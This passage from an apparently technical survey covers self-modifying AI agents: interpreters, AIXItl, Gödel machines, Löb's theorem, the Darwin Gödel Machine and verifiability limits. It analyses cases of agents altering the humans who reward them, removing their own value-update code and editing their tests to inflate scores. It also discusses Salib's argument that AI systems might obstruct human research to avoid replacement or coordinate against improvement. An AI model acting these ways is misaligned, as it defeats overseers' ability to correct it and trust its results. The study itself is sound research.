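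A fixed agent with an interpreter can therefore benefit from better algorithms almost as much as an agent that rewrites itself. Suppose an agent starts with a method that takes $n^2$ steps and discovers one that takes $n \log_2 n$. For $n = 1{,}000$, the old method takes a million steps and the new one about 10,000. An interpreter that slows everything down by a factor of 10 runs the new method in about 100,000 steps. This is still about ten times faster than the old method, and the speedup grows with $n$.

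### Savings within a constant factor

Cook and Reckhow's theorem does not cover constant factors, which self-modification can affect. For some functions, the fastest program on a stored-program machine has to modify itself, and its running time cannot be improved by any constant factor.

*k versus k+1 Index Registers and Modifiable versus Non-modifiable Programs* (Mehlhorn, Paul and Uhrig, 1992) measures the difference for a simple task, copying a block of $N$ words from one part of memory to $k$ others. The machines in the paper have a few processor registers, some of which are index registers. When an instruction refers to memory, the machine can add the contents of an index register to the address in the instruction.

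Any program that copies a block of $N$ words once needs at least $2N$ steps, because it has to load and store each word. A self-modifying program can come close to this with only two registers, one of them an index register. It first writes the starting addresses of the source and destination blocks into its own instructions, so the index register only has to hold a single count of how far the copying has got in both blocks. The program takes $(2 + 3/c)N$ steps plus a fixed set-up time, where $N$ is $c$ times the number of bits in a word.

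A fixed program can't contain the starting addresses, because they are unknown until it runs. The proof by Mehlhorn and colleagues implies that, with the same two registers and sufficiently long words, a fixed program needs at least $(2 + 1/32)N$ steps on some problems. If $c$ is 1,000, the self-modifying program takes about $2.003N$ steps on these problems and the fixed one at least $2.031N$, which is at least 1.4% slower. With two index registers and two other registers, a fixed program needs only about $(2 + 2/c)N$ steps, so slightly better hardware removes the disadvantage.

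Mehlhorn and colleagues call their result "still quite weak". Their proof requires that loading or storing a word changes the processor only in very limited ways, and they leave the general case open.

One proposal uses the slowdown from emulation to measure how far an agent can modify itself. A person with enough paper and patience can work through any program by hand, but this hardly amounts to becoming that program. The proposal therefore compares running times on the agent's own hardware:

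$$E = \max_P \frac{\text{time the agent's fastest emulation of } P \text{ takes}}{\text{time } P \text{ takes when the machine runs it directly}}.$$

An agent that can write and run machine code has $E = 1$. As a rough guess, $E$ is between 10 and 100 for an agent that can only write in a high-level language, and in the billions or more for one that has to use an external paper tape. The equivalence theorem applies equally to all three.

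The measure is useful because it makes self-modification a matter of degree, but a single program that the agent would never want to run can determine the maximum. The measure also doesn't account for deadlines. If an agent has one second for each move, a tenfold slowdown does no harm to a program that needs 0.05 seconds, but it makes a program that needs 0.2 seconds too slow to use.

The slowdown also depends on how the agent uses its interpreter. If it replaces the stored program at each modification, the slowdown stays at a factor of 10 however many modifications it makes. If each program instead runs its successor inside its own interpreter, three modifications slow the agent down by a factor of 1,000.

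### Room for the interpreter

The RAM and the RASP have unlimited memory, so neither can run out of room. Suppose instead that an agent has 1,000 bits of writable memory and a separate processor that runs the instructions stored there. A self-modifying agent can use all 1,000 bits for a new program and its data. If a fixed agent uses a 200-bit interpreter that must stay intact, it has only 800 bits left for the imitated program and its data.

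Some tasks need more than that. Suppose the new program takes up 150 bits, including its working space, and has to memorise 850 binary percepts and then repeat them. The self-modifying agent has exactly enough room. The fixed agent has $800 - 150 = 650$ bits left for the percepts. Even if it could use all 800, there are $2^{850}$ possible sequences and only $2^{800}$ states to represent them, so it must confuse some sequences with others, however much time it has.

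A fixed program written for this one task would also take 150 bits and do just as well. The interpreter needs more room because it has to be able to run other programs too. The same problem can arise with only two programs. An agent that begins with a 600-bit program for a one-time calculation can overwrite that program afterwards and use the space for percepts. A fixed program that does both jobs has to keep the instructions for the calculation, unless someone finds a much shorter way to write them.

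The processor in this example also follows a fixed rule, but it takes up none of the 1,000 bits. If the interpreter could be stored in extra read-only memory, the fixed agent would only be slower. The memory limit therefore depends on whether the unchanging part of the agent has to share memory with the rest.

The flowcharts that Reiter studied have no memory for data, so a fixed flowchart needs a larger program, rather than more memory, to imitate a changing one. If ten instructions can each be switched on or off, his fixed flowchart may need up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ copies of each instruction.

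### Automata that add to themselves

Sometimes, as with Reiter's growing program, no fixed machine of the same kind can imitate a changing one, however large the fixed machine is. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between states along labelled transitions, and accepts the string if it ends in a final state. In *Self-Modifying Finite Automata*, Rubinstein and Shutt (1993) let a transition add new states and transitions when the automaton uses it.

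One of their automata accepts exactly the strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Each time it reads an a, it creates a new state and a transition labelled b from that state to the previous one it created. After three a's, it has built a chain of three such transitions that leads to the final state. It then moves to the start of the chain, and only three b's will take it to the end.

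An ordinary finite automaton cannot do this. If it has 50 states, for example, two of the 51 strings of 0 to 50 a's must leave it in the same state. It then treats them alike, so if it accepts one followed by the right number of b's, it wrongly accepts the other followed by the same number of b's.

The self-modifying automaton can refer to only a limited number of the states it has created, which it keeps in registers. Shutt (1995), in *Self-Modifying Finite Automata*, proved that $2n + 1$ registers are enough to accept any language that a deterministic Turing machine with $n$ states accepts. A Turing machine has a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape, and the automaton represents the contents of the tape as a path of transitions. As it follows the path, it builds a new one that represents the tape one step later. This construction sometimes gives the automaton a choice of transitions,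 but Shutt showed that $2n + 6$ registers and a symbol marking the end of the input are enough to remove the choice.

A self-modifying finite automaton is more powerful than an ordinary one only if it can keep adding new states without limit. Rubinstein and Shutt observe that an automaton that can add transitions only between its original states is no more powerful than an ordinary one. More generally, Shutt points out that if a self-modifying automaton can reach only finitely many states, there are only finitely many possible transitions between them, so an ordinary automaton can imitate it. A Turing machine's rules are also fixed, but it can imitate the growing automaton because it has an unlimited tape.

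### AIXItl

AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, is a fixed agent that selects from many programs. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes the ideal as an agent that takes at most time $t$ per step and is at least as intelligent as every other program with that limit, but he thinks such an agent may not exist. AIXItl instead takes much longer than $t$ and uses the time to run all the programs that meet the limit.

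Hutter first considers a more obvious design, which puts a time-limited mixture of environments into AIXI's formula. This design must still search every sequence of actions and percepts up to its horizon. At chess, it is therefore only guaranteed to play better than programs that search exhaustively in the same way, and those play very badly in any reasonable time.

AIXItl avoids this search by letting the candidate programs do the planning. At each step, a candidate proposes an action and also states a value, which is its own estimate of the reward it will earn. To stop candidates from winning with inflated estimates, AIXItl admits only those with a proof that they never overstate their value according to AIXI's mixture. It works as follows:

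1. Before it starts to act, it goes through all possible proofs of up to $l_P$ bits and collects the programs that they show to be honest in this sense.
2. It discards every program longer than $l$ bits and sets a limit of $t$ on the time the others may take per step.
3. At each step, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action proposed by the one that states the highest value.

According to Hutter's earlier paper *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, the set-up takes time $O(l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P})$ and each later step takes $O(2^l \cdot t)$. With $l = 20$ and $t = 1{,}000$, a step takes about a billion operations, ignoring the constant. With $l = 100$, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ candidates, and a computer that ran $10^{18}$ of them per second would need about 40,000 years for a single step.

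AIXItl can follow a different program from its list at every step, so its behaviour can change a great deal as it learns. But it never adds programs to the list or changes $l$ or $t$. Even if it learns that a program one bit longer than $l$ would do much better, it can't add that program.

The length limit applies to a candidate's text, but not to what the candidate stores as it runs. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* stresses that candidates can reuse information from earlier steps, so a short candidate could read a longer program from its percepts and interpret it. But it would have to do this within time $t$ and output a high enough value for AIXItl to choose it. The proof that it never overstates its value must cover every program it might read, so it could output a high value only if it could check that value as it ran.

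The outer procedure is fixed too, so AIXItl would keep running all the other candidates even if it learned that one would always win. Schmidhuber makes this his main objection to Hutter's designs in *Gödel Machines* (2003), since they rely on proof searchers that nothing can modify. The Gödel machine can rewrite even its proof searcher if it proves that the rewrite is useful, so it can reduce the constant factors that $O$ notation hides.

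Those savings could be large. Suppose a machine has to act for a million steps and starts with a procedure like AIXItl's, with $l = 20$ and $t = 1{,}000$. If it never changes, it needs about $10^{15}$ operations. If it instead uses $10^{12}$ operations to prove that a single candidate is enough and then deletes the rest, running the million steps takes only $10^9$ more, which brings the total down to about a thousandth of the original.

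Schmidhuber accepts that the machine gains nothing from improvements it can't prove useful with the time and memory it has. If it finds no proof, it has used the $10^{12}$ operations without any benefit.

Schmidhuber's argument shows the advantage of being able to replace a search procedure, but a fixed program can have this advantage too. An interpreter that ran the whole Gödel machine ten times more slowly would need about $10^{13}$ operations in the example, still a hundred times fewer than the unchanging procedure. Schmidhuber's model itself includes a "hardwired" function that determines each state of the machine from the one before. AIXItl is slow because it can't change its search procedure, whereas the interpreter stores the Gödel machine's search procedure as data, which the machine can rewrite.

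### Agents that forget

So far, the fixed agent has had an accurate record of the past. But its memory may fail, or the environment may edit it. Orseau and Ring study this using a model in which the environment's output at each step becomes the agent's entire memory at the next. The agent's code stays the same, and its policy gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each memory it might have.

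Their Theorem 3 describes an environment in which every deterministic policy fails. For the first two steps, the environment gives no reward and leaves the agent with the same "blank" memory. The environment keeps its own record of the action the agent took at step 2. From step 3 onwards, it gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes a different action, and leaves the agent with a memory of the reward. If the agent repeats the step 2 action, the environment gives no reward and makes the agent's memory blank again.

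A deterministic agent takes the same action whenever its memory is blank, so it repeats the action from step 2 forever and earns nothing. An agent that tosses a fair coin between two actions earns an average of 1/2. Orseau and Ring give the average for a uniformly random agent as $1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. This is correct for two actions, but their environment rewards every action except one, so the average should be $1 - 1/|A|$. With ten actions, the average is 0.9 rather than 0.1, so random behaviour has a larger advantage than their formula gives.

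A pseudorandom number generator would not help, because it computes its random-looking numbers from a stored starting value. The environment would reset that value along with the rest of the memory, and the agent would make the same choice again. The theorem therefore requires truly random behaviour. Orseau and Ring compare this to game theory, where a player may need to choose at random to avoid being predictable.

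The agent may need only a little randomness. Suppose it plays L with probability 0.9 and R with probability 0.1 when its memory is blank, and always plays R after a reward. If it plays L at step 2, it eventually plays R and earns 1 at every step from then on. If it plays R at step 2, it earns a reward on about 47% of later steps. Its long-run average is therefore $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.47 \approx 0.95$. The average approaches 1 as the probability of L rises, but if that probability reaches 1, the agent is deterministic and earns nothing.

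A self-modifying agent can do even better without randomness, as long as the environment doesn't change its program. Program A always plays L, and the first time its memory is blank, it installs program B, which always plays R.

| Step | Memory | Program | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | A | L | 0 |
| 2 | Blank | A, which installs B | L | 0 |
| 3 | Blank | B | R | 1 |
| 4 | Reward | B | R | 1 |

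The agent earns 1 at every step from then on. A deterministic fixed policy with the same memory earns nothing, and a randomized one can't guarantee a reward at step 3. As with the agent that remembers only its latest percept, the running program stores a fact that is no longer in memory.

### Whether an agent can detect false memories

An agent that could tell when its memory was false might be able to allow for the error. Orseau and Ring show that an agent can sometimes tell, because a record containing an action that its policy would not have taken must be false (Theorem 1).

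The environment can easily avoid this mistake. For example, it can let ten steps pass, delete the last five from the record and change the last remaining observation. The actions in the shortened record are still the ones the agent would have taken, so the agent does not detect the edit. The environment can do this repeatedly (Theorem 2). After 1,000 steps, it has edited the memory about 100 times, and the record is about 500 steps long.

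A reliable clock would expose the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that the environment could still alter the record infinitely often if the agent seeks reward or correct predictions, because the behaviour of such agents can become predictable. The environment can then work out which actions a false record should contain. They expect that it could deceive a knowledge-seeking agent only finitely many times, since that agent's actions remain unpredictable. These arguments are informal, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge a gap in the last one, because the environment might be able to turn a true record into a false one without predicting anything.

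Changes to the agent's code would make forgeries even harder to detect. An action in the record that the present program would never take may be forged, or an earlier program may have taken it. To tell which, the agent would need to know which program was running at the time, and it would have to work that out from the same record it is trying to check.

An agent that knows it may have been deceived could instead ask which environments are likely to have produced its present memory. This is difficult, because it knows neither the time nor what it has done before. Orseau and Ring propose to count all the action sequences it might have taken equally. For deterministic environments $q$ with prior weights $w_q$, the probability of a memory $m$ is then

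$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q \sum_t \gamma_t\, \frac{\text{number of sequences } a_{1:t} \text{ after which } q \text{ outputs } m}{|A|^t},$$

where the weights $\gamma_t$ for the possible times add up to 1.

Suppose the actions are 0 and 1, the present memory is "11", and time $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, starting from $t = 1$. Two environments each have a prior weight of 1/2. The first always outputs "11", and the second outputs the list of the agent's actions so far. The first contributes 1/2 to the probability of this memory. The second can produce "11" only at time 2, after one of the four possible pairs of actions, so it contributes $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{32}$. The agent should therefore consider the first environment 16 times as likely.

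But if the agent knows that its policy always plays 1, the second environment is certain to output "11" at time 2. Its contribution rises to 1/8, and the odds fall to 4 to 1. Counting all action sequences equally ignores this knowledge, but using it leads to a regress, because the agent would have to work out what it did with earlier memories to decide what to do with this one. Orseau and Ring suspect there may be no single correct way to assign these probabilities.

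## Judging a successor one cannot simulate

Limits on computing power also make it harder to choose a successor. To value a modification, a realistic planner has to work out what the successor would do after each percept it might receive. If the successor has much more computing power than the planner, the planner cannot finish this calculation in time.

Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, points out that an agent with limited resources should be able to predict that more resources would increase its utility. But with its present resources, it can't compute what it would compute with more of them in the time its environment allows. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions per move and could transfer itself to a computer that examines 100 million. Computing one of its successor's moves would take as long as 100 of its own, and it would need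 to compute the successor's moves in many games to estimate how often it would win.

The problem is less severe if the successor is a better program for the same hardware. The agent can then run the new program as a trial, although the trial will cover only some of the situations the successor will meet. In either case, the agent needs a way to judge the successor that takes less work than simulating its whole future.

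### The Gödel machine

A proof can cover infinitely many situations. For example, a short proof that a sorting program works applies to every list it could receive. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine relies on this and rewrites itself only when it has a proof that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial program, its utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment. In the typical case, utility is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life. It takes into account the cost of all computation, including the search for proofs. The machine then works as follows:

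1. The searcher runs programs called proof techniques. Their instructions can add an axiom to the current proof or apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, so every line follows from the axioms.
2. A proof technique can also write a program called *switchprog*, which would carry out a particular rewrite.
3. Another instruction checks whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem" about *switchprog*.
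4. If it is, the machine runs *switchprog*, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The target theorem states that

$$u(\text{run } \textit{switchprog} \text{ now}) > u(\text{leave the software as it is}).$$

The right-hand side includes the benefit of any rewrite the existing searcher would find later. Schmidhuber therefore concludes, in his Global Optimality Theorem, that the machine never accepts a small improvement when it would do better to keep searching. Each rewrite is the best possible relative to the machine's utility function, axioms, resources and initial way of searching for proofs.

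Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 per step. It finds rewrite A, which would raise this to 1.5 but delete the searcher, for a total of 1,500. If the searcher kept running, it would next find rewrite B, which earns 3 per step. If that took 200 steps, waiting would earn $200 + 800 \times 3 = 2{,}600$. The target theorem for A is then false, and the machine can't prove it unless its axioms are faulty. If finding B took 900 steps, waiting would earn only $900 + 100 \times 3 = 1{,}200$, so A is the right choice even though B is the better program.

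The theorem does not imply that the machine will find the best program, or improve at all. Schmidhuber acknowledges that for some environments and utility functions the machine can never prove a target theorem. He thinks this should not worry us, because if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. But people often adopt improvements without proof because they have seen them work.

### Löb's theorem and the successor's proofs

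Proofs become harder to use when the successor relies on them too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 in their work on "tiling agents", which create successors similar to themselves. Abram Demski's project description, *Seeking Collaborators*, defines a set of properties as one that "tiles" if an agent that has them, and whose successor also has them, will avoid any modification that would change them.

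Fallenstein and Soares examine a simple agent of this kind, which has a default action for every situation and a clever but not fully trusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof, in some formal theory $T$, that the alternative is at least as good as the default. If a verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the default. Anyone who believes that $T$ proves only true statements can conclude that this agent does at least as well as its defaults.

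Now suppose the suggestion is to install a successor of the same design, which also uses $T$. The agent would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor's defaults are at least as good as the agent's own default.
2. The successor will always take either its default or an action that it has proved in $T$ to be at least as good.
3. Whatever the successor proves in $T$ is true.
4. Therefore, installing the successor is at least as good as the agent's own default.

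We can assume that $T$ proves line 1, and it can prove line 2 from the successor's source code. Line 3 causes the trouble. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement that $T$ proves $\varphi$. The agent needs $T$ to prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the claim that a given action is at least as good as the successor's default. Löb's theorem concerns any theory $T$ that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list:

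$$\text{If } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, and add "not $\varphi$" to $T$ as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. But if $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$, adding "not $\varphi$" cannot lead to a contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, which means that $T$ proves $\varphi$.

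$T$ can thus prove "if $T$ proves the statement, it is true" only for statements that it proves anyway. If it proved line 3 for every action the successor might take, it would also prove that every such action, however bad, is at least as good as the successor's default. If it proved line 3 for all statements, including $0 = 1$, it would be inconsistent.

The obstacle applies only to approval in advance. Once the successor has produced a proof, the agent can check it line by line and accept the conclusion. But before handing over control, the agent has to approve proofs that the successor hasn't found yet.

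An agent that simply assumes its successor's proofs are correct may never achieve its goal. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. If it does nothing now, it will be in exactly the same position at the next step. It reasons that it will then either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway. Because it trusts that proof, it concludes that the button will get pressed in either case and that it doesn't need to press it now. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

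This is the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button. The obstacle that stops the agent from approving safe successors also stops it from making this mistake. Replacing proofs with probabilities does not necessarily help. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system designed to avoid the obstacle had almost the same paradox.

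The obstacle prevents the Gödel machine from giving a general justification for installing another Gödel machine that uses the same theory. It also makes it hard to prove that any rewrite is strictly better than leaving the software alone, because the theory can't rule out its own inconsistency. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine's existing searcher could approve any program, perhaps even the optimal one, so the theory can't prove a limit on how well the unmodified machine might do.

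This argument does not refute the Global Optimality Theorem, which covers only rewrites that the machine has proved useful, but it may mean that few or no such rewrites exist. A machine with a known, finite lifetime could in principle avoid the problem by writing out everything its searcher might do in a finite number of steps, but it would then be simulating its own future, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

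### Partial remedies and their costs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed a remedy in which each successor uses a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ with the added assumption that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, because $T_7$ assumes that whatever $T_6$ proves is true. But after seven rewrites the agent has only ZFC left and can't justify another successor in this way. Starting with $T_{1000}$ allows more rewrites, but still finitely many, and each one still weakens the theory.

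Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is right about a certain kind of claim. An agent can therefore justify an endless series of rewrites, with the index going up each time instead of down. These are claims that a condition holds at every step, where a program can check the condition at any given step. "The agent never destroys the world" can have this form in a computable environment, but "Someone eventually presses the button" does not, because the button could go unpressed for any number of steps and still be pressed later.

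A comparison of two values can also have the right form if the agent discounts the future and can compute the utilities and the discount weights. Suppose utility is at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9. The default earns 0.6 per step and a proposed successor earns 0.5, but someone claims that the successor is at least as good. After thirty steps, the default has a discounted total of about 5.75. The successor has 4.79 and can add at most 0.42 from all later steps, so the claim is false. Any false claim of this kind fails a similar check after a finite number of steps.

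The agent therefore has to express everything it wants from its successors in this restricted form. Fallenstein and Soares could not adapt their techniques to the Gödel machine, and they consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

More recent work on tiling uses expected utility instead of proofs. Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* builds on a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, which gives conditions under which an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent would know what any program it could install would compute, so the theorem leaves out the difficulty of judging a more powerful successor. According to the Daily Alignment notes, relaxing the assumption adds an error no larger than the agent's error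 about its own future choice. This added error remains an obstacle unless it shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

### Learning from past values

Hibbard avoids both simulation and proof by having the agent learn how its own value changes. His self-modeling agent looks back at each past step $i$ and calculates how well things have gone since then:

$$\text{value}_t(i) = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}.$$

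Here $h_j$ is the history up to step $j$. The denominator scales the sum up to what the agent would receive if things continued in the same way forever. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and utilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 since step $i$, the sum is 1.607 and the value is $1.607/0.271 \approx 5.93$.

The agent adds these values to its record as if they were observations. It then looks for the program that best explains the whole record, with a preference for short programs. This program models the environment and the agent's values together. The agent uses it to predict the value that would follow each action, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. It doesn't plan beyond its next action, so it doesn't need to assume anything about what kind of agent it will later become.

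Hibbard's example is chess, where earlier research found an approximate relationship between a program's rating and how many moves ahead it searches. Suppose an agent has scored 0.40, 0.48 and 0.56 per game at search depths of 6, 8 and 10. It can predict a score of 0.64 at depth 12 without working out any of the improved program's moves. Hibbard also expects the agent to learn from others, because a short model will tend to explain the agent's improvements and theirs in the same way.

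These predictions are reliable only if the pattern behind them continues. The same straight line gives a score of 1.12 at depth 24, which is impossible if a win counts as 1. The pattern must break down at some depth, but the games played so far don't show where. An agent has even less evidence if nobody has tried a similar modification before.

Learning values from people also creates a problem, because an agent whose rewards come from people may discover that it can get more reward by changing them. Hibbard considered having the agent judge outcomes by human values as of a particular date, and moving this date forward from time to time. But an agent that plans by the values of the date currently set would then have a reason to remove the part of its program that updates the date.

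Hibbard instead proposes assigning a value of 0 to any past action that made people rate the same events more highly by changing their values. Whether this works depends on how well the agent's model generalises from past actions to future ones. He finds it hard to imagine a proof that the model will generalise well enough, and suggests that designers may have to rely on statistical confidence.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

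In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested changes in trials instead of requiring proof that they would help. They argue that in practice nobody can prove whether most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For instance, a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained.

Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code around it. This code initially provides two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each iteration then has four steps:

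1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring so far, but any agent in the archive may be chosen.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark tests and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, starting with ten and adding more if it does well. It keeps the agent only if the code compiles and the agent can still edit code.

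After 80 iterations, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included better tools for editing and for managing long inputs. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, and another that always built on the latest agent instead of keeping an archive. Both did worse than the full system.

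The agents can edit the code around the language model, but not the model itself, the archive, the rule for selecting parents or the benchmark. The system resembles an interpreter, in that a fixed outer program stores and runs agents that change. Because the archive keeps the earlier agents, one bad modification doesn't end the process. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, a bad successor replaces the agent that installed it.

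Trials often miss rare faults. If a new chess program plays very badly after a reply that occurs in 1% of games, ten independent trial games have about a 90% chance of missing the fault, and about 300 are needed for a 95% chance of finding it.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent which gets better at coding tasks gets better at modifying itself, since both involve editing code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark performance and its potential for further self-improvement. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks might have descendants that solve 45%, while one that solves 40% might have descendants that solve 55%. Their system therefore guides its search with a measure of an agent's "clade", a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants.

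Other systems leave less of the process fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, and Gödel Agent, which alters its own code as it runs. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and a newer system called Hyperagents make even the modification procedure editable. But if agents could also edit their tests, they could raise their scores without improving, much as the chess agent can replace its utility function.

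### What Rice's theorem rules out

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can reliably verify the safety of a general, self-modifying system. He claims that the same obstacle applies when the system changes, when other systems supervise it, and when the verifier relies on tests.

The argument rests on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs compute, such as always producing an output. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. This rules out a universal verifier, but it doesn't prevent a proof that a particular program is safe. A program that prints 0 whatever its input is easy to verify. A verifier can also be reliable if it accepts some programs, rejects others and gives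 no verdict on the rest. The Gödel machine works this way, since it leaves its software unchanged when it finds no proof.

Gumbau Mezquita's Theorem 7 extends the result to self-modification. Let $\Phi$ be a rule that turns each program $x$ into its successor $\Phi(x)$. He proves that, under certain conditions on $\Phi$, no algorithm can decide for every $x$ whether $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ have the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe). The proof treats this match as a property of the program $x$ and applies Rice's theorem to it.

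He then infers, in Corollary 4, that even if we know the present program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be. His own example is a counterexample. A program there counts as safe if it produces an output for every input, and its successor produces an output for no input except possibly 0. No successor is ever safe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is always right. The question in Theorem 7 is undecidable here only because we may not know whether the *present* program is safe.

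The corollary does hold for some other rules. Suppose the successor runs forever on input $y$ if the present program outputs 0 on any input up to $y$, and otherwise produces an output. Even if we know that the present program always produces an output, no algorithm can determine in every case whether it ever outputs 0, so the successor's safety is undecidable. A correct version of the corollary would therefore cover some self-modification rules, but not all those that meet the conditions of Theorem 7.

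A chess program with a fixed filter that replaces illegal moves with legal ones can rewrite everything except the filter, and so change its play forever, without ever making an illegal move. This contradicts Gumbau Mezquita's further conclusion that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety. He acknowledges that restricting the permitted modifications in this way can avoid Theorem 7, though it reduces some of the system's capacity for self-improvement.

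He also considers finite machines. An algorithm can decide whether a given property holds for one finite system, although this may take far too long, but no algorithm can do so for all possible finite systems at once. Designers who need a guarantee for one particular computer are therefore limited by computing time rather than undecidability.

His result about tests is sound but limited. If a verifier only tests a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, there is always a program that behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. This applies to benchmark trials like those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. But he also claims that every verifier that finishes in finite time must work this way, which overlooks verifiers that read the code or check a proof.

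The same omission weakens his argument about supervision. He argues that any adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a general, self-modifying AI and therefore needs its own supervisor. But a proof checker can be a short program that never changes, even if the system that finds the proofs is extremely complex. Löb's theorem shows that the difficulty lies in justifying trust in proofs the system has not yet found. A fixed checker can check each proof as it arrives, provided the system waits for the result and gives up changes that are safe but have no proof.

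### Salib's argument against self-improvement

If judging a successor is this difficult, an agent might decide not to create one. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that many AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. He holds that a more capable system threatens its less capable creator in the same way whether the creator is a human or another AI. The new system may have different goals and be hard to stop.

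Giving the successor the same training objective would not solve this problem. Suppose designers reward a system for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal into shape. If it trains a successor on the same rewards, the successor may discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original system would regard it as a failure. In current systems, learned goals are spread across billions of parameters, so the original could not easily find its own goals and copy them into the successor.

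Salib thinks that AI systems will probably learn to recognise this danger before they learn to improve themselves, and will learn both before they can give a successor the goals they want. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision is left to the AI systems. If giving a successor the right goals were easier than improving AI, systems could improve themselves without this danger, but people would probably also have solved the same problem.

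*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes the opposite view, that systems able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Both considerations can be valid, so a realistic planner has to weigh the gain in ability against the risk to its goal.

Suppose the chess agent, which earns 0.6 per step, could install a successor that would earn 0.9 per step if it still valued chess and nothing otherwise. If the goal survives with probability $p$ and the discount factor is 0.9, then

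$$Q(\text{install}) = 0.6 + 0.9 \times 9p = 0.6 + 8.1p, \qquad Q(\text{keep}) = 6.$$

The agent installs the successor if $p$ is above 2/3. For a smaller improvement, to 0.66 per step, $p$ must be above about 91%. But small changes may well carry less risk, so an agent might accept many of them while refusing to train a new system from scratch.

The decision also depends on what happens if the agent does nothing. Salib observes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, and sees this as a reason for AI systems to obstruct human research. It could equally be a reason for them to improve themselves. If the chess agent expects its owners to replace it soon, so that keeping its current program is worth only 3, it installs the successor whenever $p$ is above about 30%.

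Everitt and colleagues' Theorem 16 guarantees that a realistic planner's successors choose well by its original utility function, but it assumes that the planner knows what each successor would do. Salib describes agents that lack this knowledge, so their caution is reasonable. His argument is weaker for an agent whose utility function is stored separately from the rest of its program, because such an agent can improve its planning without changing the function. Löb's theorem gives this agent a different reason for caution, but only if it insists on proof. If it accepts learned estimates or test results, it may go ahead with the change.

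In reply to a question about gradual self-modification, Salib accepts that an agent might detect a change in its values just before it happens and stop in time. But he doubts this would work unless the agent could monitor the relevant parameters, and once its values had changed, it would no longer want to change them back.

He also argues that AI systems could jointly resist pressure to improve, perhaps by showing one another their code or because some of them are exact copies. Showing code helps only if the other systems can predict from it how the system that runs it will behave. They would face the same difficulty as an agent judging a successor, especially if the system they were examining had more computing power than they did.

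Finally, the argument applies only to systems that decide for themselves whether to improve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an outer program written by people selects an agent and instructs it to modify its code, and the agent doesn't weigh the risk to its goals. Salib recognises that people might improve AI by using systems that are unaware of their own goals. He considers this a serious danger but does not count it as self-improvement.

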